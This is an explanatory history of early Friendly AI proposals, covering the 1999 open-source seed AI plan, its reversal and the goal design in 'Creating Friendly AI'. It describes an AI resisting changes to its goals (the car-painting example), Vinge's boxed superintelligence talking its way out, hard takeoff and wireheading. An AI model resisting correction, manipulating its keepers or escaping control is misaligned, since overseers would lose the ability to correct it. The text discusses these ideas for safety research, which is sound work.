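# Early proposals for Friendly AI, and whether the public or a small expert group should build it

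## What Friendly AI meant, and the question of who should build it

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that can plan in the real world, whose actions benefit humans, and whose goals stay benevolent as it improves itself. The American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the term into use around 2000, and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that year, did much of the early work on it. Although no program of the time came near human ability outside narrow tasks such as chess, Yudkowsky and a handful of others argued that someone had to work out how to give a very capable machine good goals before anyone built one. They disagreed about who should do it. Over the next fifteen years, people argued for an open project that any programmer could join, for control by a government answerable to voters, and for a small team of specialists.

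Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term "Friendly AI" to any set of outward behaviors that a human would call friendly, whatever mechanism produced them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for stable, benevolent goals, he nevertheless ruled out designs that depended on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, because these safeguards would fail once the AI became smarter or learned the truth. He also told designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

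### AGI, seed AI and hard takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle about the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. The phrase came into wide use a little later than "Friendly AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he needed a title for a book of papers, thought "Real AI" was too controversial, and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had already used the phrase. In the book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguish the field from ordinary AI research by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

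A seed AI starts below human level, and its makers build it to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpasses them. The closest precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb written as code, and some of these rules spliced and altered others, including the rules that did the altering. Many of the results crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. Yudkowsky called it, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence and could rewrite only part of itself.

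A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human level to far beyond it that is too fast for others to respond to. In his glossary entry, Yudkowsky puts it at days or hours. He had two reasons for assuming one. The first was engineering caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue plays safe by assuming half the expected traffic, while the engineer plays safe by assuming ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Goals that survive a jump lasting hours should also survive a slow climb, but the reverse may not be true. The second reason was that he thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. A designer can easily adopt the first reason without predicting anything about the future. The second has political consequences, because a takeoff that fast would leave regulators, rival projects and the public no time to step in.

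In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) conceded that it was hard to estimate how fast an AI would improve itself. Each improvement helps the AI find the next one, but the easy improvements run out first. They leaned towards a fast rate because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time somebody solved the software problem, there might be plenty of hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed. This is a reason to take a hard takeoff seriously, but it falls well short of showing that one will happen.

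### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The underlying idea is much older than the institute. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, cites Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Later writers built on a version by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

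Good was hopeful about it and thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. His one condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and most of the later worry is about that condition. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had captured the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center. He used "Singularity" for the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and old ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

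Vinge then argued against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by keeping them behind physical barriers or building rules into them. He compared a machine behind barriers to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. (At that ratio, one second for the masters gives the prisoner more than eleven days.) Given years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the dangerous version. He thought legal bans would fail for much the same reason, because a ban in one place would only ensure that somebody elsewhere built one first.

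These are thought experiments, and Vinge allowed that none of this might ever happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might stall before anything "woke up". But if he was right about barriers, rules and bans, only the machine's own goals are left to work with. Vinge said that humans are free to set the initial conditions, but admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was right.

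The Singularity Institute's stated goal was to develop a theory of Friendly AI and implement it as software, so its founders meant from the start to be builders as well as advisers. Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded it in Atlanta in July 2000, according to a Wikipedia article reposted on a blog as *Yudkowsky* (2005). They had met on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humanity beyond its biological limits. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

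### How a self-improving system could end up with the wrong goals

The institute argued that an AI could be dangerous without malice. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that humans need energy and materials to survive, and that a powerful AI might use them for other purposes. Self-improvement was especially troubling because it was unclear whether anyone could correct the AI's goals afterwards.

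*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's introductory article, gives a deliberately simple example in which an AI in a car factory has a single supergoal, painting cars green. A supergoal is a goal that the AI pursues for its own sake. Everything else it does, such as ordering paint, is a subgoal, worth doing only because the AI predicts that it will serve the supergoal. When the factory switches to red, the AI predicts that if the engineers change its supergoal, it will paint cars red and fewer cars will end up green. Judged by its current goal, that is a bad outcome, so the AI would prevent the change if it could. A weak early system would probably fail to stop its programmers, but a seed AI grows more capable over time.

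The same reasoning is reassuring if an AI starts with good goals, because it should refuse any rewrite of itself that would spoil them. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. But an AI would tend to keep harmful goals too, so people's safety depends heavily on whoever chooses its first goals.

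Even good goals are safe only if the AI can predict how each change to its code will affect them. Yudkowsky and colleagues supposed that it might have to make a million such changes in a row without a catastrophic error. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in a hundred million per change. Ordinary testing does not achieve that, which is a large part of why the institute wanted something closer to mathematical proof and came to think that the work required rare skills.

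All this assumes an AI that reasons from explicit goals and can read and edit its own design. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided a mind into five layers, from the bottom up: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Today's leading systems are instead neural networks, programs made up of billions of adjustable numbers, which large companies train on huge quantities of data. Their abilities emerge from the training without any engineer writing them as code. In 1965, Good had guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

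Yudkowsky had considered networks of this general kind. In *Creating Friendly AI* he drew up a table of assumptions that make the designer's task easier or harder. He counted neural networks that cannot inspect themselves among the easier assumptions, because such a system would lack the skill to rewrite its own goals or to resist when programmers changed them. If humans could not observe the AI's thinking, the task would be harder, because the AI could probably hide bad intentions. Today's networks have something of both. Engineers can retrain them without the network's approval, but nobody can reliably read a network's goals from its numbers. The old arguments about stable goals therefore apply only in part, and each needs checking against the kind of system in question.

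### The people and the mailing lists

Four people recur in the dispute. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, came to believe that a very small and very able group should do the work. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted democratic governments to regulate it. Ben Goertzel argued for developing AGI in the open. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) introduces him as chairman of the AGI company Novamente and founder of the AGI conference series. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and he and Yudkowsky later debated the point at length.

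Much of the argument took place by email, among people who had known one another online for years. Hanson compiled *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) from two weeks of exchanges on the Extropians list, before the institute existed. A narrower list for "Singularitarians" opened in March 1999. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described its members' common interest as bringing about the Singularity as fast as possible. The organizers restricted membership so that people could discuss practical and semi-private matters.

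SL4 became the main venue for discussing Friendly AI. Its name is short for "shock level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". By October 2000, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were already exchanging comments about Friendly AI on SL4, as Yudkowsky mentioned in an Extropians post headed *‘friendly AI’ research*. In the same post, he dismissed Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, for getting no further than the worry that an AI asked to prove a mathematical conjecture might wipe people out to prevent interference.

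SL4 was moderated, and a 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeating the basics. A second list, called AGI, drew people who were trying to build general intelligence. When Hibbard published his main attack on the institute in May 2003, he sent it to both lists, and Yudkowsky answered on both within about a day. This speed was a strength of the format, but the participants were self-selected, and nearly everyone debating what part the public should play was someone who didn't find the subject strange.

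### Three ways for the public to take part

"Should the public build Friendly AI?" runs together three questions, and people on the lists often answered different ones.

Participation in building means doing the work, as when a volunteer programmer writes a piece of the system that the project adopts. Participation in choosing goals means deciding what the AI should value. For example, citizens might vote on how it should weigh privacy against safety, and the engineers would then build in the result. Participation in oversight means checking the builders, as when a government inspector examines a design and can order the team to stop. A society could have any one of these without the others. A closed team of ten might take its goals from a national vote but answer to no inspector, while thousands of people might contribute to an open-source project without ever asking anyone outside it what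 the AI should value.

In their 2003 exchange, Yudkowsky and Hibbard addressed different questions. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quoted Yudkowsky's view on who is competent to build AI, which was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard's reply concerned goals and oversight. He argued that corporations and governments, not the researchers they employ, would set the values of the largest AIs, and that only an agency with the power to monitor and enforce could make them protect everyone. Both men could be right, since a brilliant team can faithfully build in whatever values its employer wants. Hibbard did not expect ordinary citizens to write the code either. In a follow-up post, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he put the burden on expert designers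 to satisfy equally capable regulators that their designs were safe.

Goertzel thought the deeper disagreement was about speed. In a message that Hibbard quotes in the same post, he divided the lists into those who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected a gradual approach, for whom regulation and careful peer review were at least potentially relevant. His own guess was "semi-hard", which he did not find reassuring. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, so he could expect the public to notice and politicians to respond. This difference explains a good deal, but it bears mainly on oversight, because inspectors need time to act once a machine shows signs of real intelligence, and they would have none in a takeoff lasting hours. Volunteers can write code before any takeoff begins, and voters can settle on goals years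 ahead, so even someone certain of a hard takeoff would still have had to say why the public should be kept out of writing the code and choosing the goals.

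## The 1999–2000 plan for an open-source AI project, and its reversal

Yudkowsky at first thought that any capable programmer should be able to help build a superhuman AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out a chain of projects leading from a new programming language to a seed AI. Most were open-source, meaning that their developers would publish the code and let others change it. He wrote the plan before the Singularity Institute existed, partly to argue that somebody should found such an institute.

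He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that could build things, including weapons, atom by atom. He expected a war fought with such weapons to kill most people and possibly everyone. He roughly estimated that nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, and that AI would take until about 2020 if nobody intervened. He concluded that somebody had to bring AI forward by ten years or more, and set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005.

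### From a programming language to a seed AI

The work would begin with two pieces of software, Flare and Aicore. Flare, a programming language, would store both programs and their data as XML, a text format that labels each piece of information. Anyone can add labels to XML, so programmers could attach notes about what each part of a program was for, and other programs could read them. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of design notes for Flare but no finished design, and he apologized for describing software that did not exist.

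Aicore, the shared core architecture, would supply general abilities such as planning, working out causes and spotting similarities, and programmers would add a module for each subject. For example, someone who wanted help with a company's cash flow would write a module that could represent the accounts and detect simple facts about them. Aicore would do the rest of the reasoning, and if it had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could soon look for them in the accounts too. Yudkowsky compared Aicore to the protocols underneath the World Wide Web, and the modules to the Web's content.

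He cared most about the module for computer code. People have a part of the brain devoted to vision but nothing similar for code, so he likened a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI that understood programs could find bugs, and later versions could take over part of the design. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have an obvious reason to adopt a tool that made software cheaper to write. They would then improve it for their own profit, much as an industry had grown up around the free operating system Linux. Each improvement would also help with the real aim, because learning to understand programs is a step toward an AI understanding itself.

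Once Aicore was in wide use, the copies would share what they learned. If one person's word processor discovered a useful trick, others could download it and try it. The next step would be a "self-optimizing compiler". A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions for the machine, and an AI that could translate in both directions would be able to read its own program and rewrite it to run faster. Yudkowsky thought this step was necessary but probably not enough, since the result might be a highly optimized program that couldn't produce new ideas. A last research project, called Elisson, would try to add the missing creativity and produce the seed AI.

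He called his dates wild guesses. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year, but did not expect Aicore to have many users for at least four. That left six years for everything else, including what he described as the deepest research project humanity would ever face. He thought the project could start with about $100,000, but would need $300,000 on hand to be sure of lasting three years. The money would pay for two developers, including himself.

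Neither the seed AI nor the nanotechnological weapons arrived by 2010. AI eventually became a commercial success as a programmer's tool, much as he had forecast, but it used neural networks. In 1999 he had rejected the idea that a mind could come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", a phrase that describes today's networks better than his library of handwritten modules does.

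### Why the code would be open

Yudkowsky's main argument for openness was that a mind is too complex for any one project to build on a realistic budget. He wrote that a closed team would use up its money on a few simple algorithms and on rudimentary tools for writing its tools. Volunteers could supply the missing labor, especially for testing and debugging.

He also thought that a closed project has to pay for the work of carrying out each new idea, while a sufficiently good idea in an open project attracts more programmers. He also learned from Eric Raymond's essay on open-source development, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, that users come up with new features and sometimes a better overall design. For the same reasons, he decided against raising venture capital. An investor would probably insist on keeping the architecture private, and the project would end up with ten paid developers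 instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

Patents threatened the plan, because an American patent lasted twenty years and one on an essential algorithm could block the project until after Yudkowsky's deadline. He therefore proposed a license requiring anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use any resulting inventions, patented or not.

These arguments are about speed, so they support openness only while the project is short of labor or ideas, and they don't give anyone a right to take part. Yudkowsky was also less confident in volunteers than the talk of thousands of programmers suggests. He thought no team could turn his concept of Aicore into a working design without specialist help, and that Elisson might need a centralized effort. Most volunteers would fill in a framework somebody else had designed.

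### Volunteers without a vote

The plan gave the public no say in what the AI would value. Yudkowsky wanted to leave that decision to "whoever knows the most about the seed AI", the same person who would decide on any other feature. He dreaded that the institute's board would include wealthy donors who had never quite believed in the project. Once the seed AI worked, they might lose their nerve, or demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable.

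He did not want a vote either, whether among the project's supporters or across the whole planet. He argued that a voting system only hands power to whoever decides who can vote. If supporters could vote on the AI's goals, he saw no reason to exclude the government or any television commentator. He concluded that these were engineering questions and that the engineers should keep deciding them.

Deciding where to draw the line is difficult, but Yudkowsky's solution doesn't avoid the problem. Leaving the choice to the engineers is also a decision about who gets to choose, and it favors the people proposing it. He thought this mattered less than it seems to because he expected a superintelligence to work out the right values for itself.

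He did propose a check on the institute's power. Because the code would be open, dissatisfied engineers could "fork" the project, copying the code and continuing separately. To make this a credible threat, he wanted contracts that let staff leave as a group without penalty. The institute would publish its accounts, probably including everyone's salary, and departing staff could take its contact lists. He acknowledged that a breakaway group would still have to find a major funder, particularly if it needed a supercomputer.

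This arrangement protected the engineers from their board, but it gave other people much less protection from the engineers, since only those able to run an AI project could use it. It also had to work before the final run, because a spare copy of the code would be of little use after the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.

He wanted goodwill from everyone else or, failing that, inattention. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians" and no television craze about the Singularity. He doubted that the idea would stay so quiet, because somebody else would spread it if his side did not. Even so, he wanted to address the general public only when it became necessary, or when the institute could handle a public fight. He thought that maybe the project should reach the Singularity without becoming a political issue, if it could.

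He also planned for political interference. The project would keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or China. If a government banned AI research, contributors might have to work in secret and submit encrypted code anonymously. He still insisted that supporters must not lie to the public, and that a simplified explanation had to present the same risks and benefits as the full one. He published the whole plan on the web, but did not ask permission to carry it out.

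In June 1999 he planned to do the final run of the program across a great many computers on the Internet, and wrote in an email, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, that he had to make sure there was "an Internet capable of running it". He later dropped this plan, giving the likelihood of public or government opposition as a primary reason. He also thought the plan left too many things to go wrong. He now proposed to quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars. Thousands of people might have helped write the software without knowing that it was about to be run.

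### The change to a private team

After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the plan warning that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that the institute did not intend at that point to use an open-source method and might not need to create an AI industry. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. This plan replaced the whole sequence of Flare and Aicore releases. He had made the change by April 2001, when the page was last revised.

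He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which suggested that the project might need fewer resources than he had thought. If that turned out to be wrong, the old plan would still be a valid fallback.

Yudkowsky's stated reason in 2000–2001 for moving away from the open-source plan was that he might not need the help. He had wanted volunteers mainly because no affordable team could do all the work, so if a small team could do it, the main case for volunteers was gone. This reason is a weaker answer to his point that outsiders improve the design, since even a small project can benefit from a better idea. He did not mention any danger in publishing the code. OpenAI later made a similar move away from openness.

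The change affected only who would build the AI. The public had never had a part in choosing the AI's goals, and that stayed the same. But the engineers' power to leave with the code had depended on the code being open, and the note included no replacement for that safeguard.

### Why he had thought goal design unnecessary

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his own mistakes. In one, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalled that in 1997 he had believed he could prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. His argument began with the admission that he did not know whether life had any meaning. If it had none, he reasoned, every outcome was worth the same.

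To put the argument in symbols, let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and let *D* be how much better it would be, in that case, to build a superintelligence than not to build one. If life has no meaning, the difference is zero, so the expected gain from building is *p* × *D*. The decision therefore depends only on whether *D* is positive. Yudkowsky thought it was, because people had failed to discover the meaning of life and a superintelligence could do it for them.

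The second term could be a very large loss instead of zero. Yudkowsky had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would feel compelled to do whatever was really right, so "life is meaningless" came to mean that pure logic gives a superintelligence no particular motive. But people would still care about staying alive in that case, and a machine that killed them would be a disaster by their standards.

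Emails from the time support his recollection. In December 1998 a correspondent suggested that people would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans. Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be immoral. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers by logic, and thought that building in human guesses about morality would only get in the way. Around the same time Billy Brown, another participant in these discussions, agreed that no group of humans could impose lasting artificial constraints on a self-modifying AI. Brown took this as a reason not to build one. He proposed instead a powerful tool without a mind of its own, which could help people enhance themselves before an AI had the chance to take over.

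A fairly small worry began to change Yudkowsky's mind. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. Brian Atkins, who was then paying for the institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretenses. So he started to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it failed to find one for itself. This was his first attempt to treat morality as something an engineer had to specify.

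Yudkowsky gave up his old view slowly. *My Naturalistic Awakening* dates the break to when he was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. He compared the effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future towards a narrow set of results. Nothing about such a process makes the results good, and an AI would steer towards whatever its goals specified. When he looked again at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

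### How far this explains the private team

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* gives some support to the idea that safety concerns prompted the change. Yudkowsky wrote there that by 2001 he had abandoned the assumption that AI could not be dangerous, and complained that this had changed his strategy far too little. The one exception he gave was dropping the 1999 open-source project.

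But he also wrote that in 2001 he still thought of openness as good and scientific secrecy as bad, and still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. He is unlikely to have held those views if he had closed the project because open code was dangerous. The dates also count against that explanation, since he had announced the private team by April 2001 and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* places his full change of mind in late 2002. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events, and his early doubts in 2000 may have played some part. Still, the evidence better supports the reason he gave at the time, that the work might need fewer resources.

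Yudkowsky's new view of goals weakened the case for openness in a way he had not yet worked out. If every superintelligence finds the same correct morality, it doesn't matter who builds the first one, and the sensible policy is to get as many people as possible working on it. But if the outcome depends on goals that the designers put in, their skill and intentions matter a great deal, and speed alone is no longer a sufficient argument for openness. This doesn't by itself favor a closed team, since outsiders can also catch mistakes. Goertzel later defended an open-source project partly on those grounds.

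In late 2002 Yudkowsky decided he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write the code. Shane Legg, commenting on the 2008 post, thought this was risky. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve the problem of goals without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that somebody else would finish first. Yudkowsky had said in the post that he used to make the same kind of argument, before he took seriously the possibility that his own project could kill everyone.

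## Creating Friendly AI (2001): a design for stable, benevolent goals

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, partway through this change of mind. He no longer expected that a superintelligence would automatically be benevolent, but he still hoped that a well-designed one could notice and correct its makers' moral mistakes. Much of the book is about how to build that ability.

*Creating Friendly AI* divides the work into three problems. "Content" means getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, "acquisition" means getting it to learn how to make such decisions, and "structure" means getting it to want to learn. The paper treats only structure as unique to Friendly AI, because any intelligent machine has to acquire and use knowledge. Structure also affects who is fit to build a Friendly AI, because programmers will almost certainly make mistakes, and the better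 an AI is at recovering from them, the less skill its programmers need.

### Why an AI need not be selfish

Yudkowsky thought that the many people who assumed a powerful AI would look after itself first and resent taking orders were reading human motives into machines. Natural selection acts mainly on individual organisms, so human desires center on the person who has them. An AI has no such history, so its programmers would have to add selfishness deliberately.

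If somebody punched a young AI in the nose, it might only conclude that it shouldn't stand there next time, whereas a human's adrenaline would rise at once. To think of hitting back, the AI would have to work out that the person meant to hurt it, and that people are less likely to hit someone who retaliates. Even then, retaliation would only be a subgoal, which the AI would drop whenever retaliating did more harm than good.

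People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would turn a useful habit like retaliation into an instinct, because instincts are faster. He replied that humans need ready-made reactions because their neurons fire only about 200 times a second. A processor running at two billion steps a second can recheck its reasons almost instantly. An instinct might save the AI a millisecond, but would also make it retaliate when doing so went against its existing goals.

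He explained self-serving beliefs in a similar way, using the example of four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that she wants the perks. Another wants to help the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else. A third also wants to help, but wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her abilities. The third has the best chance, because the tribe is good at spotting lies and he can make big promises without lying. Over many generations, selection therefore favors people who honestly overrate themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI without that history is as likely to favor "an arbitrarily selected tadpole" as itself.

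Resentment and rebellion also come from tribal life. Status affected who got food and mates, so people evolved to resent exploitation and to overthrow chiefs. An AI that went wrong might still kill everyone, but it would not do so out of resentment.

This is a good argument that intelligence can exist without human motives, but it assumes that programmers write the AI themselves. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of hitting back from human literature, though he thought it might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the case in his footnote is now the normal one. A model can produce an angry reply without having anything like anger, but nobody can assume that it has learned nothing from the examples of selfishness and revenge in that writing.

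### Why it would not be kind by default

An AI without selfish motives could still be very dangerous. Yudkowsky gave the example of a traffic controller whose only goal is to keep cars moving. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, simply because it had never considered that this was bad.

Some people proposed treating AIs well so that they would return the favor. Yudkowsky agreed that almost any AI, even one that wanted to exterminate humanity, would cooperate with people while they were roughly its equals and could hurt it or had something it wanted. It would lose that reason to cooperate once it became far more powerful than people, so any friendliness that lasted beyond that point would have to be part of its design. He saw no advantage in making that friendliness depend on good treatment, which would be no easier to build and would add risks. For example, the AI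 might reward humanity with 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest.

He also expected AIs with very different goals to compete with humans for materials, because more computing power helps with almost anything. The extra benefit of turning the whole solar system into computers might be tiny, but an AI that placed no value on leaving things as they are would still do it.

### How a subgoal loses its value

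In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Everything else, including self-improvement, has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to Friendliness. In the simplest case:

value of a subgoal = value of the goal it serves × probability that it brings that goal about

The AI compares the probability of an outcome if it acts with the probability if it doesn't, so it doesn't credit an action with an outcome that would have happened anyway.

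His worked example is an AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor. Its goal is to cause a loud noise, which has a value of 100. During a thunderstorm, it observes that flashes of light come before loud noises. It assigns an 80% probability to flashes causing noise and, if they do, a 95% probability to each flash working. Flashing the monitor has a value of −1. The expected value is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75, so the AI flashes the monitor.

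No noise follows. To see what the AI should now believe, imagine 100 possible worlds. Flashes cause noise in 80 of them, and in 76 of those the AI would have heard something, which leaves 4 silent worlds. In the other 20 worlds flashes don't cause noise, and all 20 are silent. The AI must be in one of the 24 silent worlds, and its theory is true in only 4 of them. Its confidence therefore falls from 80% to about 17%. Another try is still worth about 15 after the cost. When that fails too, its confidence falls to about 1% and the expected gain to about 0.94, which is less than the cost of 1, so the AI gives up. (Yudkowsky's own figures allow for a real lightning bolt striking at the right moment, and run from 74.24 to 14.99 to −0.06.)

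The AI does not need anything like pain or frustration to stop flashing the monitor. If its liking for noise had spread to whatever came before noise, it might never have stopped. The same arithmetic can make it persistent. Suppose the programmers tell the AI that curiosity produces a very large benefit about once in a thousand tries, and the AI is 98% confident that this is true. It would take 6,086 failures in a row to lower that confidence to 10%.

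Yudkowsky used this rule to answer the worry, also raised by Minsky, that an AI might wipe people out to prove a mathematical conjecture. In his design, the proof has value only because somebody wants it, so killing that person removes the reason for finding it. The disaster could still happen if programmers made the proof a supergoal, or if the AI failed to look far enough ahead.

Looking ahead takes computing power, so an AI can't trace every consequence of every small decision. Yudkowsky proposed quick checks to flag actions that need more thought. They should flag dropping a refrigerator from a third-story window, but not opening a bottle of Coke. A million tiny decisions might still add up to a disaster without any of them being flagged. He expected that an AI clever enough to do serious harm would also be clever enough to avoid this, but he advised designers not to rely on it.

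### Treating the programmers' statements as evidence

An AI that is certain of its supergoals will defend them, as the car-painting AI did. Yudkowsky therefore proposed making the AI uncertain about what its supergoal should be and having it treat the programmers' statements as evidence.

The AI would weigh this evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information, which also applied in the monitor example. Suppose the AI estimates a 90% chance that an action is Friendly. It also estimates that a programmer would object 90% of the time if the action were unFriendly, and would mistakenly object 1 time in 10,000 if it were Friendly. A programmer then types that the action is unFriendly.

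The action is unFriendly in 10,000 of 100,000 possible worlds, and the programmer says so in 9,000 of those. It is Friendly in the other 90,000, and the programmer mistakenly calls it unFriendly in 9 of those. A single typed objection from the programmer therefore raises the probability that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 9,000 ÷ 9,009, or 99.9%.

This depends heavily on how much the AI trusts its programmers. If it expected a mistaken objection once in a hundred times, there would be 900 such worlds instead of 9, and the probability would reach only 91%. The AI's trust in the programmers also comes largely from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but didn't think it was fatal, because the AI can check their record. If only 95 out of 100 statements that they call 99% certain turn out to be true, it will learn to read "99%" as 95%. If they exaggerated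 dangers to make the AI more careful, it would likewise learn to discount their warnings.

Reassurance also has limits. If the AI learns from other sources that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are deluding themselves about everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8%. A deliberate lie could do much more damage, because programmers who lied about one thing might also have lied about the methods the AI would use to detect lies. Yudkowsky called the possible result a "philosophical crisis", in which the AI loses, all at once, its reasons for much of what it values. He hoped that greater intelligence and other parts of the design would help the AI survive such a crisis, but he could not guarantee it.

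### A goal that the AI can be wrong about

For this to work, the AI has to treat "Friendliness" as the name of something outside its mind, and its current description of Friendliness as a best guess. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. He compared it to beliefs about the sky, where an AI can change its record of the sky's color to green without changing the color of the sky.

He contrasted this with two simpler ways of defining the goal. If the AI tries to satisfy whatever its memory holds under "Friendliness", it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to satisfy. This is a form of "wireheading", in which a system pursues the signal of success instead of success itself. If the AI tries to satisfy its present description exactly, it has no reason to tamper with the description, but it will also stop the programmers from improving that description. An AI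 with external reference semantics avoids both problems. Tampering with the description wouldn't change the real thing, and the AI has a reason to accept corrections because the programmers may know something about the real thing that it doesn't.

Such an AI doesn't need a separate rule requiring it to obey. Suppose Friendliness could mean either of two things, and the AI has a 50% chance of choosing correctly by itself but a 90% chance if it asks. Asking then serves the goal better, whichever meaning is right.

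Yudkowsky showed how this could go wrong in comic dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. In the version where its supergoal is fixed, the AI sees no reason to reconsider. Another version decides that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain to achieve it. A third accepts the correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. Only the last version remembers that it has been wrong before, reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm, and asks the programmer before acting.

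The brain-rewiring version has a less obvious fault than the others. Its programmers made its goals adjustable, but it treats whatever adjusts them as its real goal. Attaching a number to each goal and calling it a probability does not solve this, because the AI may try to control whatever changes the number. External reference semantics also has a weakness, because the AI's reason to accept correction is only as strong as its remaining doubt. If it became almost certain of a wrong answer, it would have little reason to accept correction.

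### Where the programmers' judgments come from

The AI will eventually need to understand how the programmers know what is Friendly. Yudkowsky's provisional answer was "shaper/anchor semantics", in which the AI would look for the forces that shape people's moral judgments and use them to extend those judgments to new cases or to find mistakes in them.

He illustrated the idea with a traffic AI that receives thousands of separate instructions, each to move one numbered vehicle at 40 miles an hour. An accident stops the programmers before they get to vehicle 4,145. If the AI thinks its instructions had a common cause, it will infer that this vehicle should also go at 40. If a programmer had typed "39" with very little confidence, the AI might have suspected a typing mistake. Both inferences make the AI slightly less dependent on further instructions from the programmers.

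People do something similar with moral claims. If somebody proposed that a request should count half as much when it comes from a person whose last name ends in "p", most people would reject the idea because they can't see any reason for the difference. An AI that had picked up the same preference for treating like cases alike could reject it too, even if its own programmer proposed it. The AI would also consider motives. It would give less weight to a rule that a programmer was secretly ashamed of, because the rule would conflict with what the programmers had said about making good decisions. A "negative anchor" could mark some actions as wrong before the AI was able to understand why.

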